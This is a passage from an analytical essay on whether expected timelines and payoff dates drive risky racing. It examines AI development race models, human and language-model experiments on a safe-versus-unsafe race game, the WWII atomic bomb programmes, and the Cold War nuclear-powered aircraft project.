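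The 33 percent figure depends on measuring earnings per round. Two unsafe companies win the same prize as two safe ones, but sooner, and a per-round average counts this as a gain, as if they could use the saved time to run another race. If Han and colleagues had compared total earnings, safety would be better for the pair at any risk above zero, and imitation would favour safety at any risk above 67 percent, however large the speed gain. A race for a decisive strategic advantage may happen only once, so total earnings seem the more natural measure unless the actor has another reason to hurry.

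### How much does the length matter?

Neither threshold now depends on W, so once the prize outweighs everything else, shortening the race further has no effect on safety. The table shows how the thresholds change over a wider range, using the model's payoffs with c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5, B = 10,000 and no chance of getting caught. The last column is for "conditionally safe" companies, which begin safely and then copy their rival's previous move.

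| Rounds to the prize | Prize per round | Companies earn more all safe above | Always-safe companies spread above | Conditionally safe companies spread above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 34% risk | 78% risk | 77% risk |
| 1,000 | 10 | 37% | 75% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 45% | 68% | 44% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 50% | 64% | 25% |

At a 60 percent risk of disaster, unsafe companies take over in the two shorter races and conditionally safe companies take over in the two longer ones, so the model supports the idea that a nearer prize makes racers less careful. But the effect is uneven. Shortening the race from 10,000 rounds to 1,000 raises the threshold for conditional safety by 26 percentage points, while shortening it again to 100 adds only 7. A company that already expects the prize soon has little reason to change its behaviour when the date moves closer.

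Doubling the prize has almost exactly the same effect as halving the number of rounds. So if a company starts cutting corners, an observer relying on this model could not tell whether the company now expects AGI sooner or now thinks AGI is worth more.

W is also the length of the whole race, and each company follows one rule from start to finish. The model therefore compares short races with long ones and does not predict whether a company will become more reckless near the end of a race.

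### Why a distant prize can favour safety

In a very long race, two safe companies each earn 1 per round after paying for safety, and two unsafe companies each earn 2 if they avoid disaster. An unsafe company earns 2.4 per round against a rival that always stays safe. Against a conditionally safe rival, it earns 2.4 for one round and then 2, because the rival becomes unsafe too. That one round of advantage is enough to win the prize in a short race but hardly matters in a long one.

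Conditionally safe companies therefore earn 1 with each other and about 2 against unsafe companies, while unsafe companies earn about 2(1 − p) against either. Across the two pairings, the conditional companies earn more in total when 3 is greater than 4(1 − p), or when the risk is above 25 percent. But two unsafe companies earn more on average than two safe ones until the risk reaches 50 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, imitation makes the companies safer than is good for their earnings, and Han and colleagues want policy to encourage risk-taking in this range.

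That recommendation is much weaker than the early-regime result. "Social welfare" in the model is the average payoff of the racing companies, so it leaves out any harm a disaster does to customers or the public. The 50 percent threshold also depends on assuming that safety takes half of a safe company's revenue. With no chance of getting caught, the threshold is 2c/b, so if safety cost 0.2 a round instead of 1, two safe companies would do better than two unsafe ones at any risk above 10 percent.

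The model also leaves the risk of disaster out of a conditionally safe company's payoff when it faces an unsafe rival, even though the company itself is unsafe in every round after the first. If it ran the same risk as its rival, conditional safety would spread only above 50 percent, and the range in which companies are too safe would disappear in this example. Long races would still favour safety more than short ones, but by less than the table suggests.

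Close monitoring alone can also make companies "too safe." If unsafe companies get caught in half of all rounds, a safe company often has the whole market to itself, and always-safe companies spread at any level of risk. Yet when the risk is below 33 percent, companies would earn more if all of them were unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that lighter monitoring would raise welfare in such cases, but they again count only the companies' earnings.

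### Uncertain dates and changing plans

Nobody in a real race knows its length, W. Since payoffs in the model depend on B/W, an uncertain company should average the prize per round over the possible lengths. Short races weigh heavily in that average, so the chance of an early finish matters more than the average forecast, as it does in the decision to enter a race. Suppose a company thinks that 1,000 and 100,000 rounds are equally likely. The average length is 50,500 rounds, but the average prize per round is about 5, the same as in a race of roughly 2,000 rounds. Conditional safety would then spread only above a 64 percent risk, compared with 30 percent if everyone were sure of 50,500 rounds.

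Han and colleagues mention other complications. Unsafe work that comes to light could delay the whole field, talk about how close AGI is could change how people race, and reaching AGI may require winning several smaller races of different lengths.

The assumption that companies imitate successful strategies is harder to defend for this topic. Companies can do so only after seeing how earlier races ended, and a race for decisive advantage may have no successor. If two companies in the early regime instead reasoned about each other, with the same 1.5-fold speed gain, each would want to be unsafe against an unsafe rival at any risk short of certain disaster, because being safe would leave it with nothing. Against a safe rival, each would want to be unsafe only if the risk were below 67 percent. Above 67 percent, the companies could settle into both being safe or both being unsafe, depending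 on what each expects the other to do.

The original model also lets every company compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead has companies compete only with those they are connected to in a network. The results barely changed on a regular grid, where each company had the same number of competitors. When a few companies had many connections and most had few, unsafe play became less common at nearly all settings, in both short and long races. The AI industry probably looks more like this uneven network, so unsafe play may be less common than Han's thresholds suggest.

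*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, instead of assuming fixed strategies. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' full speed. If the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, there is a chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. That chance stays the same or rises as the gap between capability and safety research widens.

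In the model, when the two firms are level, they pause if capability is only a little way past the safety threshold and race if it is far past, even though the danger is then larger. The time needed to catch up may help explain this. If safety research advances half as fast as capability can, firms that are one year of full-speed capability work past the threshold need a two-year pause, and firms that are five years past it need a ten-year pause. If the hazard rises in proportion to the gap, the point at which firms switch to racing depends on how heavily they discount the future, but some racing remains even if safety research advances almost as fast as capability can. The model has no finish line, so the firms' choice depends on how far capability has outrun safety rather than on how close they are to AGI.

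### People and language models in the same race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tests this kind of model on real people, using the per-round payoffs behind the table above. The experimenters recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Safe play moved a player forward 1 step and unsafe play 1.5. Players earned between 0.6 and 2.4 units a round, and whoever had made more progress at the end won 100 units. A winner who had been unsafe in every round then had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the group, while losers did not face this risk.

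Before collecting data, the experimenters predicted that people would play more safely at a 90 percent risk than at a 60 percent risk. They found no difference (a standardised effect of 0.03, where 0.2 is conventionally small). Players in the 10 percent group, which the experimenters added later, played unsafely more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the regression and the discussion both support the direction reported here. The similar behaviour at 60 and 90 percent counts against the sharp thresholds in the imitation models. At its standard setting, the experimenters' own imitation model predicts 98 percent unsafe play at a 60 percent risk and 2 percent at a 90 percent risk. It matched people's behaviour only after the experimenters added a lot of random noise.

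In a further analysis, the experimenters found that a player's odds of being unsafe were about twice as high if their rival had been unsafe in the round before. Players who began unsafely also had higher odds of being unsafe later, by roughly a quarter to a third.

The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead was associated with 26 percent lower odds of unsafe play in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and 21 percent lower odds in another (p = 0.113). Only the first result was statistically significant, and only just. Among players who had just been unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to be unsafe again. Falling behind may therefore push cautious players into taking risks without affecting reckless ones much. All of these patterns came from exploring the data and don't establish causation.

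Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game in August 2026. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafely 56 percent of the time. The seven models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. Most of the models tended to repeat a few patterns of play, while people's play varied much more. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, with about half of its runs matching no common pattern.

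Race position had no consistent effect on the models. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. But when the prompt described its executive as keen on risk, it was unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). It is also unclear how well language models follow the game. Pham and colleagues found that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. They didn't run this test on the seven models, so errors in tracking the race may or may not explain some of the differences.

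Neither experiment varied the expected length of the race, which was nine rounds for every group, so they did not test the central prediction about time. The prize came to about 11 units per expected round, well above the 4 units of revenue in the payoffs, so every group was on the early side of Han's divide. Unsafe players also couldn't bring the finish closer, because chance decided when the game ended. A direct test would keep the prize at 100 and tell one group to expect nine rounds and another to expect a hundred.

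### When a disaster hits everyone

In Han's main model, and in both experiments, a disaster hurts only the company that took the risk. Han and colleagues also tried versions in which a safe rival loses some or all of its earnings as well. This made little difference in short races, because a safe company facing an unsafe one would miss the prize anyway. In long races it made companies less safe. If the rival lost everything, conditional safety would spread only when the risk was above 50 percent, rather than 25 percent. Even then, a company could lose no more than it had earned in the game, which is much less than what people worried about advanced AI fear losing.

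Polborn models this larger loss. Each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions improve its chance of winning, but a catastrophe destroys everyone if the least careful player crosses a threshold that nobody knows in advance. A player that is more careful than its rivals gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all players loosen their restrictions to the same level, which depends on the player that values victory most.

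How much risk racers take also depends on how decisive a small technical lead would be. If the slightly stronger player almost always wins, everyone drops their restrictions as far as possible, even if victory is worth very little compared with the harm of a catastrophe. In this model, players who believe AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage can therefore take extreme risks even if they have no belief about when it will arrive.

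In Polborn's model, players are more careful when they have more rivals, because one player's extra risk is less likely to change who wins. If victory is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe, each player's incentive to loosen restrictions a little further is about a third smaller with five players than with two. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

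When the number of firms passes a critical level, firms race even though they expect to end up worse off than if no one built AGI. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect them whether they took part or not, "so they may as well participate". For example, suppose that winning is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −4, and anyone's AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing one. Building AGI is then worth 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so a firm with no rivals would choose not to build it and get 0. But if a rival will build AGI anyway, staying out is worth −1.2, while racing with an even chance of winning is worth −0.85. The firm therefore races, even though it would prefer that AGI could not be built. This may be why some executives call for regulation while spending billions on AI.

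In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger when there are few firms and reduce it when there are many. If a firm could convincingly commit to going slowly, its rivals would slow down too.

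In this model, the arrival date is a result of the race. Adding firms both brings AGI closer and shifts spending away from safety. Crowded industries would therefore have shorter timelines and weaker safety than concentrated ones, even if no firm had cut its precautions because it thought the finish was near.

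## Why did some countries drop the atomic bomb and others build it?

During the Second World War, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States all looked into building an atomic bomb. They started from the same physics, because German chemists had discovered in December 1938 that uranium nuclei can split, and physicists everywhere read about it before wartime secrecy set in. Germany and Japan never went beyond laboratory work, while the United States, with British help, built an industry to make the bomb. The technology was the same, but the countries had different expectations of when a bomb could be ready, so the case is a useful test of whether those expectations decide who races. The test is imperfect because the countries also differed in money, safety from bombing and fear of their rivals.

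There were two routes to a bomb. One used uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common form. The other used plutonium, which forms inside a nuclear reactor and chemists can extract. Both needed factories of a kind nobody had built before.

### A date inside the war

The MAUD Committee, a group of British scientists set up in 1940 to study whether a bomb was possible, gave the first detailed forecast in its July 1941 report. Imperial Chemical Industries, a manufacturer the committee had consulted, estimated that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943 if no major difficulty arose. A plant making enough for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million. The committee expected the weapon to bring "decisive results in the war" and asked for the work to be given the highest priority.

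The Americans had been less hopeful. In May 1941 the physicist Arthur Compton, who led a review for the National Academy of Sciences, wrote in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that atomic bombs could "hardly be anticipated before 1945". He still recommended six months of intensified research, because he thought the struggle might last "a decade or more" and did not want an enemy to get the bomb first. In a war that long, even a late bomb could still matter. The request was also modest, since he estimated that reaching a usable chain reaction would cost around $2 million.

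A second report from the Academy, on 11 July, disappointed Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, Bush and his colleague James Conant received a draft of the British report a few days later. According to the draft, a bomb could be ready in about two years and would be small enough for existing aircraft to carry. In October Bush took the matter to President Roosevelt, who approved faster research but reserved the decision to build factories. Roosevelt approved the factories in June 1942.

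The nearer date was probably only part of what persuaded them. The draft also contained a calculation that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, which made one look more feasible. It also made Germany look more dangerous, because the MAUD Committee knew that Germany had gone to great trouble to obtain heavy water, a material used in some reactors, and thought any capable physicist was likely to hit on the British approach.

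The forecast was far too optimistic. The American uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about $1.2 billion, roughly sixty times the British figure. They had produced enough uranium for one bomb by August 1945, about twenty months after the date Imperial Chemical Industries had given and three months after Germany surrendered. If Bush had known the true date and cost in 1941, he would have had a much weaker case for a weapon to use against Germany, though Compton's argument about a long struggle would still have applied.

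Britain believed at least as firmly as the United States that a bomb could be built soon, but it did not build its own during the war because it had few workers and factories to spare and lay within range of German bombers. In 1943 it merged its project into the American one.

### Germany asks for a date

The German Army Ordnance Office, which developed weapons, took over most fission research when war broke out in September 1939. It first raised the question of a timetable on 5 December 1941, according to Walker (2005) in *Eine Waffenschmiede?*, a history based partly on papers recovered from Russian archives. By then the advance into Russia had stalled, and Hitler wanted the arms industry to work faster. Popp and de Klerk (2023) write in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* that the office now had to concentrate on projects that would give results within nine months.

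The British forecast of two and a half years would have failed that test too. Even before the crisis, a project lasting several years had not looked useful to German officials, because they expected to win before a bomb could matter. According to Walker, most Germans in 1940 and early 1941 thought the war was practically won and saw no need for a miracle weapon. When the crisis came, officials needed help sooner than a bomb could arrive.

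The German scientists avoided naming a date for a bomb. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the project, wrote in November 1941 that Germany could not expect to produce heavy water on a large scale in 1942 without many more workers. He did not mention explosives. In February 1942 the army physicist Kurt Diebner and his colleagues estimated in a long review of the work that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of explosive. They listed the bomb last of three tasks to begin once an experimental reactor was running. The same month, Heisenberg told senior officials in *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive of "unimaginable force" but very hard to obtain.

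German Army Ordnance concluded that neither side could win the war with nuclear weapons, and handed the project to the civilian Reich Research Council. Its judgment about the enemy mattered because fear of an American bomb could have given Germany a reason to hurry even if a German bomb was far off.

Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, met the physicists and several generals on 4 June 1942. Heisenberg wrote in his prepared text that reactors might "one day" lead to explosives a million times more powerful than existing ones. He also warned that American laboratories were at work, and that atomic energy could suddenly decide the war if it lasted several more years. In a passage quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Speer later recalled hearing that production would take at least two years, even with maximum support. The government continued the reactor work on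 a modest scale and did not order a bomb.

The minimum Speer remembered, two years from that meeting, would have ended in June 1944, before Germany's surrender in May 1945. It was no longer than the wait the British had accepted. But "at the earliest" sets only a lower limit, whereas Imperial Chemical Industries had named a date it thought achievable. Speer was also writing after the war, and Heisenberg's text for the meeting gives no figure in years.

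The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* treats the June meeting as the point at which Germany abandoned the idea of a bomb, though nobody had designed a weapon or planned a factory. The research continued, and in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024) Walker describes Speer as a generous supporter of it, although Popp and de Klerk put the project's cost for the entire war at only about 10 million marks.

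### The rocket that took just as long

The V-2, a long-range ballistic missile, cost Germany about 2 billion marks, or 200 times as much as its nuclear project. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) calculate in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that this burdened the German economy about as heavily as the $2 billion Manhattan Project burdened the American one. The V-2 programme used some 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced labourers, a third of whom died, and produced more than 600 rockets a month. Germany was therefore able and willing to put industrial resources into an unproven weapon.

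Army engineers had been developing the rocket since the 1930s, and PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb* describes a commitment that lasted throughout the war. Popp and colleagues instead date the rocket programme from the summer of 1942, after Speer had given up on a bomb. Their date would make the comparison unusually clean, because one minister would have chosen between two weapons in the same season. But given the earlier work, Speer was probably deciding whether to move a well-advanced project into mass production.

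The first V-2s struck Paris and London in September 1944, 27 months after the June 1942 meeting. The rocket therefore took longer than the minimum Speer remembered for the bomb. Speer may have expected the rocket much sooner, but in early 1942 it could hardly have met Army Ordnance's nine-month deadline either. If Army Ordnance had applied that deadline strictly, both projects would have stayed small.

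The rocket did offer visible progress. When V-2s kept exploding from the heat of re-entry, engineers packed glass wool between the explosive and the outer wall, after which about 70 percent reached the ground before detonating. Engineers could not improve a bomb this way. Even the MAUD Committee, which was sure of its physics, admitted that it could not test the main principle on a small scale, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material and a factory to make it. A minister therefore had much better reason to believe a projected completion date for the rocket than one for the bomb. Hitler also cared more about the V-2, and Speer was reluctant to bring up the bomb with him without clear results to show.

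### Ten years for Japan

A Japanese navy committee under Captain Yoji Ito met between July 1942 and March 1943 to decide whether a bomb was feasible. *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (2016) reports that the members estimated Japan would need ten years to build one. They thought the United States was probably working on a bomb but that neither it nor Germany could finish one during the war. The committee then disbanded, and Ito turned to radar and other electronic weapons.

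This fits the claim about time and racing very well, because any benefit would have come long after the war and the committee saw no rival to forestall. The physicist Yoshio Nishina, who led separate research for the army, may have reached the same view. Guinnessy's *Atomic plans return to Japan* quotes the nuclear weapons expert Herbert York, who believed that Nishina had said at the end of his project that not even the United States could develop a bomb during the war.

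Nishina's laboratory kept trying to enrich uranium anyway, until bombs destroyed its equipment in April 1945, and another branch of the navy funded a group in Kyoto, which initially received less than $80,000. Spending this little hardly counts as racing, and some historians suspect that Nishina mainly wanted money for his cyclotrons, the particle accelerators used in nuclear research. The Japanese case is also weak evidence because search parties went as far as Mongolia and Burma without finding useful uranium ore, so Japan could not have built a bomb even if Ito's committee had forecast that it would take two years.

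| Forecast | Expected wait for a bomb | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Compton, May 1941 | At least three and a half years | Research continued |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | Two and a half years | The United States, with British help, moved towards building factories |
| German physicists, June 1942, as Speer recalled it | At least two years | Work stayed at laboratory scale |
| Japanese navy committee, March 1943 | Ten years | The committee disbanded and small projects continued |

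Only Japan forecast a clearly longer wait than the other countries. If Speer remembered correctly, Germany expected to wait no longer than Britain did. The governments differed more in the period they compared the wait with, which was nine months in Berlin and up to a decade in Washington.

Germany and Japan each judged fairly well how hard it would be for them to build a bomb, but wrongly assumed that the same difficulty would stop the Americans. The United States bombed Hiroshima 29 months after Ito's committee last met.

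### Cost, bombing and scientific error

Historians have several other explanations for Germany's failure to build a bomb, and some of them leave little for the date to explain.

The strongest argument concerns resources. The uranium route used about two thirds of the Manhattan Project's money and labour, and by the end of the war Oak Ridge was consuming nearly 1 percent of American electricity. Germany generated less than a third as much electricity as the United States. Popp and colleagues conclude that a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach whatever its leaders had decided. After the war, British officers secretly recorded ten captured German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England. In the transcripts that Bernstein and Cassidy published in *Bomb Apologetics*, Heisenberg says that he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to ask for 120,000 men.

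Plutonium would have been cheaper. The American plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, cost about $390 million, which Popp and colleagues equate to half the cost of the V-2 rocket programme. Popp and de Klerk had earlier estimated only 100 million marks for the first bombs. They seem to have spread the cost of Hanford and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory over a year's output of 36 bombs. That makes the estimate too low, because a country that wants even one bomb must first build a reactor and a chemical plant, though they can be small. Still, Germany's spending on the V-2 shows that money alone did not rule out plutonium.

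Bombing and sabotage came too late to explain Germany's decision. Norwegian commandos destroyed 500 kilograms of German heavy water in February 1943, eight months after Speer met the physicists. Raids like this help explain why the German reactor never worked. Even before then, the prospect of air raids might have discouraged planners from building large factories. But material shortages were partly a result of the uranium project's low priority. Germany took 370 tonnes of uranium oxide from Belgium, and the project received none of it.

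The role of scientific error is harder to assess. On the night of the Hiroshima news, Heisenberg told a colleague that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. Bernstein and Cassidy point out that his method was wrong and that his own numbers gave 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry. Heisenberg admitted he had never worked the problem out, because he had never believed anyone could obtain pure uranium-235. But Diebner's review had given officials a range of 10 to 100 kilograms, so a belief that the bomb would weigh tons was not their reason for rejecting it.

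Germany's effort was hurt more by the lack of anything like the memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote in a few days in early 1940. They explained how a bomb could work and roughly how much material it would need. They underestimated the amount, but their work gave the British government a basis for action and led to the MAUD Committee. Without such a document, Popp and colleagues argue, German officials had no sound basis for a large commitment. They also had no sound basis for estimating when a bomb could be ready.

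### Did the physicists hold back?

Popp and his co-authors argue that Germany never started a bomb programme, so it is a mistake to ask why one failed. In their 2023 paper, Popp and de Klerk also argue that Heisenberg and even Army Ordnance deliberately avoided successes that might have prompted politicians to order a bomb.

This argument is based on a series of missed opportunities in Germany. In 1940 the chemist Paul Harteck borrowed 15 tonnes of dry ice for a reactor experiment that needed perhaps 12 to 20 tonnes of uranium oxide. Diebner and Heisenberg sent him only 185 kilograms, and the experiment failed. For most of the war Germany also had no working cyclotron, which was then the only way to make samples of plutonium. When Speer offered to build cyclotrons in 1942, Heisenberg declined, saying that Germany lacked experience, although a colleague of his had learned to use one in California.

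The delays do not prove a deliberate strategy, although Popp and de Klerk argue that so many in the same direction cannot be a coincidence. A project that nobody considers urgent will also go short of uranium, staff and equipment, and every shortage will delay it. Walker finds no sign in Heisenberg's well-documented work that he slowed it down, although he thinks Heisenberg could have pushed harder. Heisenberg's close colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker even applied for a patent in 1940 or 1941 that described a plutonium bomb, which would be surprising if he hoped to keep the authorities from thinking of one. But by August 1941 the institute's next reactor patent left explosives out, and Walker sees growing unease among the physicists from about that time. In the 2026 paper, Popp and colleagues leave the question of motive open.

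The idea that the German physicists restrained themselves has a long history. It is central to Thomas Powers's book *Heisenberg's War*. A review of the book, the London Review of Books' *War on Heisenberg*, accepts that they wanted a reactor and not a bomb, but adds that Heisenberg apparently thought a bomb impracticable. Bernstein and Cassidy trace the idea to Farm Hall, where von Weizsäcker said on the first evening that the physicists had not wanted to succeed "on principle". Max von Laue, another captive, wrote in 1959 that the physicists had worked out a shared account over meals, that they had not wanted the bomb, either because they could not have finished it during the war or because they did not want it at all.

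Von Laue's letter weakens the case that the expected completion date was decisive, because he counts that date as part of the excuse. At Farm Hall, von Weizsäcker also said they were "all convinced that the thing could not be completed during the war", and Diebner complained that officials had cared only about immediate results. Both men had just learned that the Americans had succeeded where they had not. The better evidence comes from before Hiroshima. Army Ordnance asked for a timetable in December 1941, and within a few months it had judged that the bomb would not affect the war and given up the project.

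### How much did the date explain?

The dispute over Heisenberg is about why German physicists were pessimistic, which matters less for explaining what the government did. An official who hears that a bomb will not be ready during the war has the same reason to refuse money for a factory whether the physicist is being honest, mistaken or evasive.

The German physicists had reasons to be vague about when a bomb would be ready. Abraham Esau, who managed the project before and after the army did, warned them not to talk too much about a bomb. If they promised one and had nothing to show after two years, he said, they would be lost. But those who seemed useless to the war risked being sent to the front. The safest course was to describe an enormous payoff without giving a date, as Heisenberg did in February 1942.

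The time needed to build a bomb also depended on how much a country was prepared to spend. Speer remembered an estimate of two years "with maximum support". A richer country could have finished sooner by spending more, while a country that spent 10 million marks was certain to finish late. It therefore makes little sense to treat cost and time as separate reasons for Germany's decision.

With those allowances, the date and the short window together are a good explanation for the refusal in 1942 to move from the laboratory to the factory. They explain less about 1940. Popp and colleagues think Germany could have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944 only if it had started by about the middle of 1940 and had a great deal of luck. At that time nobody had asked how long a bomb would take, so nobody had rejected one as too slow. Germany had just defeated France and did not seem to need one.

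Germany spent much more on the V-2 rocket than on the bomb because Speer could put more trust in the rocket's forecast and Hitler wanted the rocket more. The expected date alone doesn't explain the difference. Given what Germany spent on the V-2, it might well have funded the bomb if physicists had firmly promised one by 1943, but they could not honestly have made that promise.

### When the German threat disappeared

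The American project provides a second test, because one of the main reasons for building the bomb disappeared before it was ready. Robert Furman, who ran the project's foreign intelligence, said that the project "was built on fear" of a German bomb. General Leslie Groves, its commander, believed he had to assume that Germany was making a full effort until he had proof to the contrary.

Reassuring evidence did little to change that assumption. Peierls went through German physics journals in the early years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. The scientists needed for one were still publishing on other subjects. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, read a German paper suggesting that its authors were far behind, but he warned that it might be a deception. Overestimating Germany cost only money, but the opposite mistake could have been catastrophic. The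 same imbalance also helps explain the later missile gap.

Groves had set up an intelligence unit, the Alsos mission, in the autumn of 1943 to find out what Germany was doing. The museum's *The Race for the Bomb* recounts that by November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. If the Americans had been racing only to stop Germany from building a bomb first, they should have slowed down or stopped at that point, but they did neither.

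Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left in December 1944. He is the only scientist known to have quit because there was no German bomb. In a 1985 essay, he recalled the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers.

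Japan had become a target before Goudsmit reached his conclusion. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in a secret memorandum that they might use the bomb against the Japanese. That month Allied military chiefs set the planning date for Japan's defeat at 18 months after Germany's. At the end of the year, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* forecast the first uranium bomb for about 1 August 1945 and reported that a second design, once expected in late spring, had run into trouble. On those forecasts the bomb would still be ready well before the Pacific war ended. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom the museum quotes, describes the change of target from Germany to Japan as gradual.

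Momentum also helped keep the Manhattan Project going. Popp and colleagues think it had become so expensive by 1944 that nobody could seriously have considered stopping it. Its leaders may not have wanted to explain spending $2 billion on nothing. But continuing could also have been sensible given the remaining cost, because the factories were nearly finished. The first Hanford reactor had started up in September 1944, and the largest building at Oak Ridge was a few months from operation.

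Events after August 1945 help distinguish between these explanations. Oak Ridge had produced about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium by mid-August, and it produced another 165 kilograms by the end of the year, after Japan had surrendered. The wars against Germany and Japan can't explain this later production. Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, but this is only one man's recollection, published four decades later.

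Documents from 1941 provide firmer evidence. Compton was already thinking about a struggle of a decade or more, and the MAUD Committee had written that the effort would not be wasted if the war ended first, since no country would want to be without such a weapon. Some advocates of the bomb were therefore planning for a period that extended beyond the war from the beginning. They said so before anyone had spent much money, so the idea cannot have come from the momentum of a huge project.

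## Are programmes cancelled when the payoff date slips?

The end of the war set a deadline for the wartime bomb projects, although nobody knew exactly when it would come. Peacetime programmes have no such deadline, so officials can respond to a missed date by setting another one. Four Cold War programmes in aviation, missile defence and computing fell well behind their original promises, and only the first of them ended with a clear decision to stop.

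### The nuclear-powered aircraft

From 1946 to 1961, the US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission tried to build a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air almost indefinitely. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Triumph of Political Gravity over Nuclear Flight* (2024), the Air Force insisted in 1947 that a demonstration flight was only five years away. Experts who met at MIT the following year predicted at least fifteen years and a billion dollars, and warned that guided missiles might make the bomber obsolete by then.

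GAO, Congress's auditor, later traced the changing dates through official documents. The table combines its findings with the Air Force's 1947 promise.

| Date of forecast | What officials expected | When | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Demonstration flight | 1952 | 5 years |
| December 1950 | Engine ready for a subsonic aircraft | 1956 or 1957 | About 6 years |
| December 1953 | Intercontinental bomber | 1960 at the earliest | At least 6 years |
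| March 1955 | Bombers in service | 1963 | About 8 years |
| July 1959 | Any important military use | About 1970 at the earliest | At least 10 years |
| July 1960 | Test flight | Mid-1965 | 5 years |

After thirteen years of work, a test flight was as far away as it had been at the start, and a useful aircraft seemed to be getting further away.

For most of that time the programme continued despite the delays. In April 1953 the National Security Council decided that national security did not require the programme, and the Pentagon removed all new money for it from the next budget. The contractors carried on with unspent funds, and by November 1954 the Air Force was again calling the need urgent. GAO lists eight successive sets of aims for the programme between 1952 and 1961.

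The hurry to fly may have delayed a useful aircraft. Herbert York, then the Pentagon's research director, complained in July 1959 that most of the $900 million spent so far had gone on shortcuts to an early flight. Very little had gone towards a reactor powerful enough for a good bomber. The engineers were still at least four years from an aircraft that could "just barely fly". Effort aimed at an early milestone can't cause such a delay in the race models, where more effort always brings the finish closer.

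John F. Kennedy ended the nuclear aircraft programme on 28 March 1961, two months after becoming president. It had cost $1.04 billion, and no aircraft had flown on nuclear power. In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*, Kennedy called the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future "still very remote". He added that even a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. According to Daily Mirror's *Kennedy Kills Project to Build Atomic Airplane* (2011), supporters had been promising a flight in 1963 for less than $200 million, and General Electric, which was building one of the two engines, publicly disputed both of Kennedy's claims.

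The two sides were partly talking about different dates. The programme's allies in Congress knew that the 1963 aircraft would be a slow showpiece, but they wanted to fly one before the Soviet Union did. Kennedy cared about when the Air Force would have a bomber it could use.

Kennedy's stated reason fits the claim that a distant payoff makes actors quit, but the payoff had also become less valuable. Missiles had improved greatly, and in the same message he asked for ten more missile submarines and doubled the production capacity for Minuteman missiles. President Eisenhower's last budget had already proposed halving the work on the nuclear aircraft.

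Kennedy's decision on another bomber, the B-70, shows more clearly how a date can matter. He wrote that the B-70 would not be available in large numbers until well after 1965, by which time the country would have many long-range missiles. The bomber would therefore miss the period before the missiles arrived, when it would have been most useful. Even so, he kept a small number of prototypes in case the missiles performed worse than expected. Finishing them would cost about $500 million more, half of what he expected the nuclear aircraft to need for its first flight.

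### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that could destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was supposed to let a president decide in the early 1990s whether to build such a defence. Its planners hoped to use directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams).

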